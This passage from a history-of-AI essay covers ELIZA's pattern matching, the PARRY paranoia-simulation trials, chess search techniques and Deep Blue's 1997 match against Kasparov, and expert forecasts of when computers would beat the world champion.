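where 0 stands for any number of words. The rule splits the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The reassembly rule is

(WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU)

where 3 means the third part. The reply is "What makes you think I hate you". ELIZA would do exactly the same with "It seems that you blargle me", because the rule makes no use of what the third part means.

ELIZA can use a rule only if it fits the sentence. If the rule were (0 YOU 1 ME), it would require exactly one word between "you" and "me". It would fit "It seems that you hate me" but not "It seems you love and hate me", so ELIZA would have to try another rule for the second sentence. The last rule for the keyword "you" is (0 YOU 0), which fits any sentence containing the word.

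ELIZA also shortens its input when it reaches a comma or full stop. If it hasn't yet found a keyword, it deletes everything up to that point, and if it has, it deletes everything afterwards. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, a user types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." ELIZA drops "Well", changes "my" to "your" and "me" to "you", and returns the rest as its reply. When it finds no keyword, it makes a remark with no content or goes back to something the user said earlier. Later in the sample, the user types "Bullies", and ELIZA brings back a stored phrase to ask whether this has anything to do with the boyfriend, which looks like insight into the user's life.

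Weizenbaum chose a role that suited these limits. His main scripts made ELIZA respond roughly like a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly reflects patients' statements back to them. A psychiatrist is one of the few people who can appear to know almost nothing about the world without seeming odd. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose. As Weizenbaum pointed out, the patient supplies the background knowledge and reasoning that the psychiatrist seems to have.

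An interrogator in a Turing test would not be so helpful. ELIZA could not add two numbers or explain a rook move, and a quirk of the MIT computer system prevented its users from typing a question mark. Weizenbaum gave no figures for how often people mistook ELIZA for a human, so there is no score from its early use to compare with a pass mark.

### PARRY and the psychiatrists

The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues at Stanford University did collect such figures for PARRY, a program that simulated a man with paranoia. They wanted to test their theory of the condition. Before reporting any trials, Colby, Weber and Hilf (1971) said they would consider the simulation successful if psychiatrists conducting a diagnostic interview could not tell its behaviour from a human patient's.

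PARRY looked for particular words and phrases to classify each of the interviewer's statements as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. For example, "You are mentally ill" counted as an insult, and any mention of electric shocks counted as a threat. The program then adjusted three numbers, for fear, anger and mistrust. An insult raised anger, a threat raised fear, and either one raised mistrust. A friendly or neutral statement lowered all three. PARRY then chose a reply from lists of ready-made sentences, according to the topic and the current levels. If it had detected an insult and the anger level was high, it might pick a hostile question such as "Do you know what you are doing?"

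A strong version of the program had a delusion about the Mafia, and its levels rose steeply. A weak version only hinted at suspicion.

*A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation of Paranoid Processes* (Colby, Hilf and colleagues, 1971) describes the first experiment, in which eight psychiatrists each interviewed two patients by teletype, a human diagnosed with paranoia and a version of PARRY. The researchers did not tell them that one patient might be a program. After each reply, the psychiatrists rated the patient's paranoia from 0 to 9. The researchers also sent transcripts to 105 randomly chosen psychiatrists, 33 of whom returned usable ratings. Together the two groups produced 41 comparisons between PARRY and a human patient.

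| Version of PARRY | PARRY rated more paranoid | Equal | Human rated more paranoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Weak | 4 | 2 | 18 |
| Both | 15 | 6 | 20 |

Colby and colleagues left out the ties and found that PARRY was judged more paranoid than the patients in 15 of the remaining 35 cases. That is 43%, which is not reliably different from the 50% they would expect if the two were indistinguishable. But this figure combines results for two versions of PARRY. Most judges found the strong version more paranoid than the human patients and the weak version less paranoid. The results show that the researchers could control how paranoid PARRY seemed, which was one of their aims, but not that either version matched the patients.

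The choice of illness helped PARRY. Three clinicians who interviewed early versions diagnosed brain damage, because the program misunderstood them and gave irrelevant answers. In the experiment, judges sometimes took these mistakes for symptoms of the illness. When PARRY answered a question about avoiding the underworld with a remark about the power of gangsters, one psychiatrist called the reply a non sequitur and suggested that the patient had become "so defensive about the underworld he's decided not to answer directly".

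One of the researchers also helped PARRY by reading the psychiatrists' questions before they reached the program and correcting any misspellings. She did not change its replies. The human patients had no such monitor, although Colby sat with them and typed for those who couldn't.

Nobody in this experiment was trying to spot a machine, and Colby and colleagues made clear that they were not playing Turing's game. They thought it unwise to tell judges about the program, because judges who know tend to ask questions designed to expose it instead of questions about the illness. This is sensible in a study of paranoia, but an interrogator in a Turing test asks questions to expose the machine.

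*Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients ...?* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) describes a second experiment, which came closer. Colby and Hilf sent pairs of transcripts to 100 psychiatrists and told them that one patient in each pair was a program. Of the 41 who replied, 21 picked out the program correctly, or 51%. To address the objection that psychiatrists know patients but not computers, they sent the same pairs to 100 members of a professional society for computing. Of the 67 who replied, 32 were right, or 48%.

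Both results are close to chance. The samples are small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, about 36% to 66% for the psychiatrists and 36% to 60% for the computer scientists. They are probably still too narrow, because all the judges read interviews by the same eight psychiatrists. Readers in the first experiment could see differences between PARRY and the patients, but those in the second evidently did not know which differences indicated a machine.

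### Whether PARRY passed a restricted test

The 1972 result resembles a pass of the Turing test in some ways. The judges compared a machine with a human, knew that one of the two was a machine, and had to say which. They were wrong in 55 of 108 cases, or 51%. In a three-party test, a 51% win rate would satisfy both the 50% rule and the more lenient 30% rule. If it counted, a machine would have passed the Turing test 25 years before Deep Blue's victory.

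But nobody in the experiment was an interrogator in Turing's sense. The interviewers did not know about the program, and the judges, who did, could not ask questions. A judge who suspected that PARRY was choosing ready-made sentences could not test this by changing the subject or repeating a question. Colby and Hilf accepted that this mattered. They thought the ideal judges would be experts in both psychiatry and computing who conducted the interviews themselves, and they said their 1971 program would fail such a test because its grasp of language and concepts was limited.

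PARRY's human rivals also differed from Turing's human witness in that they were not trying to help the judges. They were patients on a locked ward who talked about threats from the Hell's Angels and did not know they would be compared with a machine. In informal trials, Colby and colleagues had found that ordinary judges could not tell a person from a simple program if the person joked or ignored the usual rules of conversation. A machine can therefore do well in such a comparison partly because the human doesn't behave as the judge expects.

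PARRY passed a test in which experts read short interviews on one subject and guessed which patient was a program. If this counts as a restricted pass, restricted chess should count too. In that case chess came first by 58 years, since Torres y Quevedo's endgame device dates from 1914.

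## 1957 to 1997: how search brought chess programs to the champion's level

Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 by searching more than a hundred million positions a second. Faster hardware was only part of the reason this was possible. A program that examines every continuation needs about 30 times as much computing for each extra ply (one move by one player), so a machine a thousand times faster would look only about two plies further ahead. Programmers made deep search practical by finding ways to skip most of the positions without changing the move the program chose.

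### Alpha-beta search

The most important of these methods is alpha-beta search. It chooses the same move as minimax search but skips positions that cannot affect the choice. Shannon's small example, in which White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, shows how it works. Minimax search scores all nine positions.

| White's move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +1 | +3 | +5 |
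| Second | −7 | skipped | skipped |
| Third | −6 | skipped | skipped |

The program begins with White's first move and scores all three replies. Black would choose the reply that scores +1, so White is sure of at least +1. The program then turns to the second move, where the first reply scores −7. Black can therefore hold White to −7 or less, so this move is worse than the first whatever the other two replies score, and the program skips them. The first reply it scores to the third move is −6, so it skips the other two replies there as well. The program has scored five positions instead of nine and still plays the first move.

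The saving depends on the order in which the program examines moves. If it looked at Black's weakest replies first, it would score eight positions. If it also took White's moves from worst to best, it would score all nine.

In a deeper tree the program keeps two numbers. Alpha is the score White is already sure of, and beta is the score Black can already hold White to by playing differently earlier in the line. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* gives an example in which White is to move, alpha is 1 and beta is 6. White's first move scores 3, so alpha rises to 3. The second allows a reply that scores 2, so the program drops that move. The third scores 7, but Black would avoid the position by choosing the earlier alternative that limits White to 6. The program can therefore ignore White's remaining moves there.

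Suppose every position has b legal moves and the program looks d plies ahead. A full search scores b^d positions. With the best possible order and an even number of plies, alpha-beta search scores only

2 × b^(d/2) − 1

In Shannon's example b is 3 and d is 2, which gives 5. With 30 moves and six plies, the number falls from 729 million to 53,999. The exponent halves because the program must consider every reply to the move it finally plays, but needs only one good reply to reject each of the others. It can therefore look twice as far ahead for roughly the same amount of work.

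Regan puts the number of legal moves in a typical position at between 30 and 40. Even with good ordering, each extra ply multiplies the work by about six, the square root of 36. A thousandfold increase in speed therefore adds nearly four plies instead of two.

### Move order, stored positions and forcing lines

The best case requires the program to try the best move first, although finding that move is the purpose of the search. Programmers worked around this problem with iterative deepening. The program searches to one ply, then restarts and searches to two, then three, and so on, each time beginning with the moves that did best in the previous pass. If each pass takes six times as long as the one before, all the earlier passes together add only about a fifth to the time of the last one (1/6 + 1/36 + … = 1/5). The program also tries "killer" moves early, which are moves that have just refuted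 a similar line.

An earlier pass also gives the program an estimate of the final score. The program can set alpha and beta close to that estimate, which lets it skip more positions. If the true score is below this range, programmers say that the move has "failed low". A fail-low shows only that the intended move is worse than it seemed, so the program has to search again with a wider range. Fail-lows became important in the dispute over the 1997 match.

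Different orders of moves often lead to the same position. For example, White can advance a pawn and then bring out a knight, or bring out the knight first. A program that stores the scores of positions it has searched can look up the score when a position recurs instead of searching it again. To find stored positions quickly, the program assigns a fixed random number to each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares, 768 numbers in all, with a few more for matters such as castling rights. It combines the numbers for the pieces on the board into one number that labels the position. After an ordinary move, it only has to replace the number for the moved piece on its old square with the number for that piece on its new square.

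The remaining problem is where to stop. Shannon had already proposed following captures and checks until the position was quiet, but a position can look quiet and still contain a threat. In an endgame that Regan analyses, White can exchange queens and come out a bishop and a knight ahead, which an engine would score at six or seven pawns. Black is not in check and has nothing to capture, but Black's king can then attack both pieces with its next move, win one and draw the game. White can also give a series of harmless checks first, and each check with its reply delays the loss of the piece by two plies, perhaps beyond the point where the program stops.

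The builders of the chess machine Deep Thought handled some of these cases with singular extensions. If one move in a line is much better than every alternative, the score of the whole line depends on it, so the program searches that move more deeply. A program may look ten plies ahead in most lines and thirty in a few.

Later shortcuts risked missing the right move. With the null-move method, the program lets the opponent move twice in a row. If its own side is still in a very strong position, the program assumes the original position is good enough and stops searching it. Another method searches moves less deeply if they ranked low in the previous pass. According to Regan, this second method can reduce the added computation for each extra ply from a factor of six to less than two.

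### From Mac Hack to Deep Thought

Early programs discarded moves that looked unpromising, as Shannon's type B strategy required, instead of examining every move to even a small depth. McCarthy's *AI as Sport* (1997) dates the switch to examining every move to about 1969 and mentions David Slate and Larry Atkin, the programmers of the Chess 4.x series. The switch made programs play better because the earlier ones had sometimes discarded good moves.

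The speeds before 1996 in this table are approximate, since a program's speed varied with the position and the machine.

| Year | Program | Hardware | Positions per second | Rating or result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Mac Hack Six, by Richard Greenblatt and others at MIT | PDP-6 computer | Under 100 | Stronger than most casual players |
| 1978 | Chess 4.7 | Cyber 176 mainframe | A few thousand | Lost to David Levy, scoring 1½ points |
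| 1983 | Belle | Custom chess circuits | 160,000 | US master rating (2200) |
| 1983 | Cray Blitz | Cray X-MP supercomputer | Tens of thousands | World computer champion |
| 1988 | Hitech | Custom parallel circuits | 175,000 | First program rated above 2400 |
| 1988–89 | Deep Thought | Custom chess chips | 700,000 | Beat grandmaster Bent Larsen; rated 2552 |
| 1996 | Deep Blue | IBM supercomputer with 216 chess chips | 100 million | Lost to Kasparov, 2–4 |
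| 1997 | Deep Blue, improved | IBM supercomputer with 480 chess chips | 100 to 200 million | Beat Kasparov, 3½–2½ |

Mac Hack already stored positions it had seen before, but its successors gained strength mostly by searching deeper. In 1980 Belle, built by Ken Thompson and Joe Condon at Bell Laboratories, tied with the program Chaos for the world computer championship and won the play-off convincingly. Marsland (1990), in *A Short History of Computer Chess*, calls this win perhaps the best evidence up to then that a deeper search can more than make up for a lack of chess knowledge. Robert Hyatt's Cray Blitz began as a selective program but switched to examining every move once a faster computer was available.

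Speed was only part of what made a chess program strong. Cray Blitz won the 1983 championship although Belle examined several times as many positions. Hitech was only slightly faster than Belle, yet its rating was about 200 points higher. Hitech's designer, Hans Berliner of Carnegie Mellon University, had put much more chess knowledge into the evaluation function.

### What one more ply was worth

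Chess programmers needed a way to predict how strong a faster machine would be. Programs rarely played strong humans, and games between programs did not give a rating on the human scale. Thompson therefore had Belle play itself, with one side searching a ply deeper than the other. He converted the scores into rating differences and found that each extra ply added roughly 200 points at the depths he tested.

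The rule weakens as the search gets deeper. In a later experiment, Condon and Thompson found diminishing returns beyond seven plies. DeCoste, in *The Future of Chess-Playing Technologies*, written shortly before the 1997 match, cites work that put the decline at around ten plies. Diminishing returns would be expected if a shallow search already finds the right move in most positions. Self-play results are also suspect at any depth because both sides have the same evaluation function, so the deeper search covers nearly everything the shallower one does and a little more. A human opponent has different strengths and may steer the game into positions that the function scores inaccurately.

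By 1990 two groups had drawn opposite conclusions about how far deeper search would take chess programs. Regan reports that Berliner's team, after extensive experiments with self-play, expected that deeper search without more knowledge would not produce world championship chess in the foreseeable future. Feng-hsiung Hsu and his colleagues on Deep Thought projected a rating of 3400 for a machine that searched 14 or 15 plies, with extensions beyond 30.

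Hsu later gave a lower target of 13 plies for beating Kasparov, according to an attendee's notes on one of his lectures (Fotland 1998, *Deep Blue chip talk*). He put Hitech at 9 plies and Deep Thought at 10. Three more plies at 200 points each would have raised Deep Thought's rating from 2552 to about 3150. Kasparov was rated 2820 before the 1997 match, and Deep Blue's score against him corresponds to a rating of about 2880, or anywhere from 2780 to 2990 within one standard error. That gain is closer to 100 points per ply than to 200, even though Deep Blue also had a much better evaluation function. The ratings may not be strictly comparable, but the shortfall from 3150 is large. Regan concludes that Deep Blue fell between the two projections.

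### Deep Blue

Hsu and Murray Campbell had built Deep Thought and its predecessor ChipTest as students at Carnegie Mellon. IBM took up the project in 1989. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, the company was attracted by the recognition that beating the champion would bring. Hsu recalls in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* (Hsu, 1999) that one of his original goals was to see what would happen if someone made a machine like Belle a thousand times faster. Belle examined 160,000 positions a second, so the goal was about 160 million, which Deep Blue reached.

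Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), the designers' account of the 1997 machine, describes a general-purpose IBM computer with 30 processors, each controlling 16 chess chips, for a total of 480 chips. Some reports from the time of the match give 32 processors and 512 chips. Each chip could generate legal moves, score positions and carry out a short search by itself.

One processor searched the first few plies and passed the resulting positions to the other processors, which searched a few plies more and passed their positions to the chips. The chips searched the last plies, which contain nearly all the positions. In quieter play, the machine's speed came close to the often-quoted 200 million positions a second, but it was about 100 million when there were many forcing moves. The average in the longer searches of the 1997 match was 126 million.

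Shannon's evaluation function had a handful of terms, while Deep Blue's recognised about 8,000 patterns, from a particular piece on a particular square to complicated arrangements of pawns and attackers around a king. It added up the values of these patterns, which were hard to set. In *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991), a collection of panel statements, Hsu reports that strong players had revised Deep Thought's function several times without much benefit, and had occasionally made the machine worse. He thought they had introduced their own prejudices, and he preferred to specify only which features matter, such as isolated pawns, and to use statistics from grandmaster games to determine how much.

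IBM nevertheless relied heavily on grandmasters before the 1997 match. Joel Benjamin worked full-time on the machine's chess knowledge from August 1996, and several other grandmasters tested it. Hsu had concluded that speed was not enough against a grandmaster, who would learn the machine's weaknesses during a match. Gerald Tesauro, an IBM researcher who had built one of the world's best backgammon programs, used neural networks to help tune the evaluation function.

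Deep Blue also had an opening book, a stored set of moves for the start of the game. Benjamin and other grandmasters compiled its roughly 4,000 positions by hand, and the team checked each one with an overnight search. When a game left the book, the machine could draw on a database of 700,000 games. It gave a bonus to moves that strong players had often chosen with good results, but the search could lead it to choose a different move.

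### Philadelphia, 1996

Kasparov easily beat Deep Thought in two games in 1989. In February 1996 he played the first version of Deep Blue in Philadelphia, over six games under normal tournament conditions, for a $500,000 prize fund. He lost the opening game, the first time a reigning champion had lost to a computer under such conditions. He then studied its play, won three of the next five games and drew the other two, winning the match 4–2.

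Most experts expected Kasparov to win the rematch as well. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997) report in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that the usual prediction was for him to score at least four points out of six.

### New York, 1997

The rematch ran from 3 to 11 May 1997, with $700,000 for the winner. Kasparov had prepared to play slowly, avoid early fights and wait for the machine to evaluate a position incorrectly. This worked in the first game, where he gave up a rook for a bishop and a pawn, a kind of exchange whose value computers often miscalculated, and won the endgame.

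Deep Blue won the second game. Playing White, it slowly outplayed Kasparov in a closed position, where experts thought computers were weak, and he resigned. Spectators on the internet soon found that he could have drawn by perpetual check, an endless series of checks. Deep Blue had missed this because the line was a little longer than its search. Kasparov had missed it too, and in *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch* (Kasparov, 1997) he explains that he trusted the machine's calculations and assumed it would not have allowed an escape.

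The next three games were draws. Kasparov had the better chances in all of them, and he missed at least one win in the fourth. In the last game, he allowed a well-known sacrifice on his seventh move and resigned after 19 moves. Schaeffer and Plaat think he played two moves in the wrong order, and Kasparov's spokesman later confirmed a mix-up of this kind. Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* gives a different account, in which he knew that the move invited the sacrifice but assumed Deep Blue's opening book did not cover it. Without this game the score would have been level, but on either account it shows little about how well the machine could search.

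Schaeffer and Plaat did not think the match had shown that Deep Blue was the better player, at least not yet. They thought Kasparov had played better chess but failed to use his opportunities.

Regan's later analysis does not support them. He estimated playing strength by comparing each player's moves with the choices of a much stronger engine. For the 1997 match he got 2850 for Deep Blue and 2585 for Kasparov, with margins of error of 190 and 260 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The method also gives Deep Blue a lead of 305 rating points in the 1996 match, which it lost 4–2. Regan notes that his figures measure accuracy more than the difficulty of the problems a player sets the opponent, and that the accuracy they measure is similarity to the judging engine. That probably favours a computer. Kasparov may have played less accurately in 1996 and still known better how to beat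 this particular opponent.

### The disputes over the 1997 match

The most serious accusation was that a human had intervened. In the second game Kasparov expected Deep Blue to bring its queen forward and win material, but it played a quiet bishop move that he thought only a few of the world's best players could have found. He could not see how a machine capable of that move could miss a draw a few moves later. He compared the game to the "hand of God" goal that the footballer Diego Maradona scored with his hand in 1986.

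Schaeffer and Plaat explained the choice by how the program searched. Deep Blue first rated the queen move highest, but a deeper search scored it lower than expected, because Kasparov would have got good play in return for the lost material. The machine then spent about 15 minutes on the position, instead of the usual three, and found that the bishop move kept the advantage without giving him that play. The search was deep enough to find this, but not deep enough to find the later draw. The official appeals committee found no cheating, and nearly all independent observers agreed.

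Distillations, the magazine of the Science History Institute, reports that Campbell later attributed another puzzling move, an apparently illogical sacrifice, to a glitch in the program. Kasparov had been looking for either a hidden grandmaster or a flash of insight behind it.

Kasparov's complaint about preparation was stronger. Deep Blue's team could study thousands of his games, while he had seen very few of the machine's. Before the match, DeCoste had suggested that IBM let the machine play hundreds or even thousands of games and give them to Kasparov. IBM kept its preparations secret and did not give him the complete printouts he asked for during the match. IBM was also the organiser as well as his opponent, so it paid the officials. Schaeffer and Plaat accepted this as a legitimate concern but noted that he had not raised it in 1996, when he won.

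IBM could also change the machine between games. *BYTE* magazine's *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov* describes this as one of the two crucial improvements after the 1996 defeat. Kasparov wrote that he had faced a "quickly changing opponent". The practice was not unfair in itself, since human players also adjust between games and Kasparov had a grandmaster on his own team. But a team that prepares for a single opponent may produce a machine that is especially good against him, which affects what the result can prove. Deep Blue never played a match against another top grandmaster, and Schaeffer and Plaat thought the style of the former champion Anatoly Karpov might have given it trouble.

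A second match would have helped to answer these doubts. Kasparov proposed ten games over 20 days that autumn, with an independent organiser and the whole prize going to the winner. He also wanted the records of ten games that Deep Blue had played against a neutral opponent. The designers refused to commit to a rematch, as the Associated Press reported in *Kasparov Wants Rematch With IBM*. IBM later retired the machine. Its known record against Kasparov is therefore limited to 12 games, in which two different versions scored a total of 5½ points to his 6½.

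### A champion that could only choose moves

Despite these disputes, the match showed that a machine can play champion-level chess without general intelligence. Even if Kasparov was slightly the better player, Deep Blue had played at his level, and it was still the narrow machine that Davis had described after the 1996 match. It could not explain why it had moved its bishop, so Kasparov had to ask IBM for printouts.

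Some of the computer's moves, however, looked human. Schaeffer and Plaat thought that few people would have picked the computer as White if someone had used the second game for a Turing test. Chabris made a similar guess about chess masters shown the second and sixth games without the players' names. In Turing's 1948 experiment, too, the judge had only the moves to go by. Kasparov was almost in that judge's position, and he suspected a human was involved. But he knew he was facing a computer, and these were two selected games. In the first game, commentators had laughed at some typical computer moves. The comparison mainly shows how much easier it is to pass for human when chess moves are the only evidence.

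The result also started an argument about whether Deep Blue was intelligent. IBM claimed on its web pages that the machine did not use artificial intelligence. Korf, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, called this inaccurate because chess was one of the field's original problems and alpha-beta search was one of its standard methods. Both sides could agree that Deep Blue had no general intelligence, but they disagreed about whether a method counts as artificial intelligence when it works in only one domain and does not resemble human thought.

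### McCarthy's racing fruit flies

John McCarthy thought computer chess had reached its goal in the wrong way. The Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists use because it is simple and breeds quickly. McCarthy complained that chess programmers had behaved like geneticists who bred flies for racing. Such geneticists would have learned some science, he wrote, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". In a draft paper written before Deep Blue existed, McCarthy (1989) had already complained that chess programming had become a sport and a business, and pointed out that Deep Thought had used millions of times as much computation as the grandmaster it beat.

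McCarthy named three human methods that chess programs lacked. People ignore most of the legal moves. They reason by analogy, so if a move fails in one position, they reject it in a similar one unless something relevant has changed. An early Soviet program did this, but later programs spent most of their time rejecting the same moves millions of times. People also divide a position into parts, such as the two sides of the board, and think about each part before considering how they interact. McCarthy imagined chess on a board 8 squares deep and 32 wide. He expected that humans would play it almost as well as ordinary chess, but that existing programs would face too many moves to search deeply. He proposed bringing these methods back through tournaments with severe limits on computing power, perhaps one second per move on identical machines.

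Part of this criticism is hard to dispute. Programmers were competing in tournaments, and a faster circuit was a safer way to win the next one than a theory of analogy. Jonathan Schaeffer, who had written a strong chess program himself, wrote in the 1991 panel that most of the work was "engineering, not science". He complained that nobody understood how search and knowledge interact or what errors they produce together.

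But Schaeffer also listed the unexpected power of brute-force search among computer chess's contributions to artificial intelligence. Marsland observed that nearly every method proposed by reputable experts in artificial intelligence had failed at chess, while seemingly mechanical ones had worked. He thought this had forced researchers to accept search as an essential part of intelligent systems. David Wilkins, another member of the panel, noted that minimax, alpha-beta search and iterative deepening had spread to other areas of artificial intelligence, although chess had received very little funding. Chess also had a clear measure of success, whereas in language research, Wilkins wrote, it could be hard to tell whether the latest thesis was an improvement at all.

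McCarthy and his critics were partly addressing different questions. He wanted to learn how people manage to play well with so little calculation, which Deep Blue does almost nothing to explain. His critics had learned that in chess, enough calculation can replace the judgement people use. By 1990 some of them hoped that this would not be true of another game. Thompson (1990) suggested that Go might become the *Drosophila* that chess had failed to be. A Go position can have up to 361 legal moves, and McCarthy thought that even computers would have to ignore most of them.

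The race also showed that a machine could play champion chess without general intelligence. The only conclusive way to prove this was to build such a machine, and the programmers who wanted to win had the strongest reason to try. McCarthy's restricted tournaments might have left the question open for much longer.

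## 1986 to 1997: forecasts of both dates and the probability of their order

Before 1997 nobody knew that calculation would be enough to beat the champion. Forecasters had to guess both when a computer would win and what kind of program would do it, though most gave only a year. In this section, as in the 1989 survey, a computer counts as champion if it beats the reigning champion in a match.

### A graph and a survey

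In *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?* (1986), David Levy, an International Master who had been betting against chess programs since 1968, extrapolated from the performance ratings of programs from 1967 to 1985. The extended trend line reached the champion's level in 1994.

Three years later, at the world computer chess championship in Edmonton, 43 computer scientists and strong players used their own judgement to answer the same question. Levy and Monty Newborn printed the results in their 1991 book *How Computers Play Chess*, and Jay Whitley summarised them in the thread by Phelps and Whitley. The mean answer was 2005, excluding anyone who answered "never". Whitley thought the median was about 2000. The median is the better guide to what a typical expert thought, because a few very late answers can raise the mean a lot without affecting the median.

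The individual answers varied widely. Feng-hsiung Hsu said 1994, Larry Kaufman 1995, Hyatt 2000 and Levy 2014, while David Cahlander said it would never happen. Hsu had good reason to be confident, since his program Deep Thought won all five of its games at that championship, according to Game AI Forum's *6th World Computer Chess Championship*. Levy's answer is surprising because it was 20 years later than the date his own graph gave. He had won two bets against people who expected faster progress, and he may have trusted that experience more than the graph.

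Some people outside the survey were even more optimistic than Hsu. Keene's *Computer slayer* (1989) reported that Hans Berliner, the designer of Hitech, expected computers to outplay the champion within four years. Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery also expected this within four years, according to Compute!'s *Deep Thought* (1990).

Kasparov was the best-known sceptic. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) recall that a questioner at a press conference in January 1988 asked him whether a computer could defeat a grandmaster before 2000. He replied, "No way." Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen ten months later. In November 1989 Kasparov told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that no computer would beat the world's best player before the end of the century.

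Kasparov reasoned that human players would adapt and find strategies that kept them ahead, perhaps by studying how the machines played. That same month an IBM representative announced a plan for a machine that would examine a billion moves a second, and Kasparov replied that he would find a way to deal with computers once they were strong enough to worry him (Chess for All Ages (2015) reproduces a report of the visit). Human adaptation is a fair objection to extrapolating ratings, because a program may earn its rating against opponents who have not prepared for it and then do worse against one who has. Kasparov adapted during the 1996 match, but his slow, waiting play in 1997 was not enough to win that year's match.

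### Hyatt's passed pawn

In 1993 Whitley asked Hyatt whether his estimate was still 2000. Hyatt had moved it to between 2010 and 2020, and his explanation is the most detailed argument in the thread.

Hyatt had been trying for a couple of years to make his program evaluate an isolated passed pawn. A pawn is passed if no enemy pawn can block or capture it on its way to the last row, where it can become a queen, and isolated if no other pawn can defend it. Such a pawn wins some games and loses others. The program has to evaluate whether it can hold the pawn, advance it, or only tie up its pieces defending it and lose it anyway. To find out by search, it would have to look past the creation of the pawn and the regrouping of both sides' pieces, which is much too far ahead. Hyatt could usually tell the cases apart himself, but he couldn't write a rule for doing so.

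Hyatt's program had met the problem two weeks earlier. Playing black from a solid position, it created an isolated passed pawn and rated its position highly, then got so tied up protecting the pawn that it was lucky to draw. As an example of a "good rule, wrong circumstance," Hyatt also described a program with a large bonus for placing a rook on the seventh row, where it usually attacks pawns. In one game there were no pawns on that row, but the program kept its rook there until it was too late.

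Hyatt thought programs already searched deeply enough. He expected programs using tactics and general rules of this kind to beat masters and perhaps International Masters, but not Kasparov or Karpov.

He was largely right about what was missing. Simon and Seirawan (1997), in *The implications of deep blue vs kasparov*, point out that Deep Blue's speed only doubled between its two matches. They estimated that each extra ply of search multiplied the work by four or five, so doubling the speed added only about half a ply. Yet grandmasters who watched saw a different quality of play, and Simon and Seirawan concluded that most of the improvement came from chess knowledge.

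But Hyatt expected the knowledge to take around 20 years, and IBM's team added enough of it in little more than a year. He also treated one unsolved problem, judging isolated passed pawns, as if the whole result depended on it. A program can misjudge these pawns and still win a match if it gains more elsewhere than it loses on them.

### How the forecasts compare

After the 1997 match, Levy (1997) reviewed two decades of predictions in *The Meta-Science of Prediction in Computer Chess* and compared them with two extrapolations, one from the number of positions examined per second and the other from the yearly improvement in playing strength. The main forecasts, measured against the actual date of May 1997, are as follows.

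| Forecast | Made or reported | Date given | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy's graph | 1986 | 1994 | 3 years early |
| Berliner | 1989 | By 1993 | 4 years early |
| Hsu | 1989 | 1994 | 3 years early |
| Kaufman | 1989 | 1995 | 2 years early |
| Survey median | 1989 | About 2000 | 3 years late |
| Survey mean | 1989 | 2005 | 8 years late |
| Levy's own answer | 1989 | 2014 | 17 years late |
| Adams | 1990 | By 1994 | 3 years early |
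| Hyatt, revised | 1993 | 2010–2020 | 13 to 23 years late |

The size of the errors depends on what "champion" means. Levy concluded only that Deep Blue belonged in the top four with Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand, not that it was the strongest player in the world. If the milestone is being stronger than every human, a computer reached it after 1997, so the forecasts of early dates were less accurate than the table suggests and the forecasts of late dates were more accurate.

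On the match reading, the graph was much more accurate than Levy's or Hyatt's later judgement. The graph and the survey median each missed by three years, in opposite directions, but the graph was drawn up three years earlier and so forecast further ahead. It is fairer to compare the trend with a single expert's opinion, and the trend was the safer choice.

A chart in Moravec's *Robot* (1998) shows the rating of the best chess machines climbing steadily from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997. From the 1956 figure to Deep Thought's 2552 in 1989, the average gain is 53 points a year. At that rate, a machine would reach 2820, Kasparov's rating before the 1997 match, in 1994. Over the whole period of the chart, the average gain is about 46 points a year, which gives a date of about 2000. Because a difference of seven points a year moves the date by six years, a trend of this kind can't be trusted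 to within a year or two.

Forecasting a program's rating from computer speed requires an estimate of how many points extra speed adds. Richard Title, another contributor to the 1993 thread, used the rule of 200 points per ply. He estimated that a PC with the new Pentium chip would be about four times as fast as existing PCs, which would add less than one ply of search depth, so a program rated 2400 would reach 2600 at best. Robinson (1995) gives a lower rate for programs above 2500, about 40 points for each doubling of speed.

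In the longer searches of the 1997 match, Deep Blue was about 180 times as fast as Deep Thought, which is about 7.5 doublings of speed. By Robinson's figure, those doublings add 300 points, for a rating of about 2850. Deep Blue's score against Kasparov implies a rating of 2880, so Robinson's figure was much closer than the rule of 200 points per ply.

Deep Blue had a much better evaluation function as well as more speed, so the close agreement can't mean that speed alone explains its strength. Past gains had always come from several sources. Moravec credits a ten-millionfold increase in the lines a machine could explore, but also better scoring of positions, stored openings and endings, and a few good ideas selected by trial and error. A line drawn through past ratings therefore includes the usual rate at which programmers solved problems like the one Hyatt identified, even though he saw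 no remedy for it and nobody could say in 1986 which problems they would solve next.

A trend can also stop, and Robinson added a warning about the overconfidence that had led leading computer scientists to lose bets to Levy. Computers reached the champion's level when the trend predicted partly because IBM was willing to pay for a special machine. When Simon and Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would become champion within ten years, they had almost no past results to extrapolate from.

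### Kurzweil's two dates

Conversation, unlike chess, had no rating scale or long record of results from which to forecast. Turing had expected machines to fool judges 30% of the time by about 2000, and later forecasters had little more evidence than he did.

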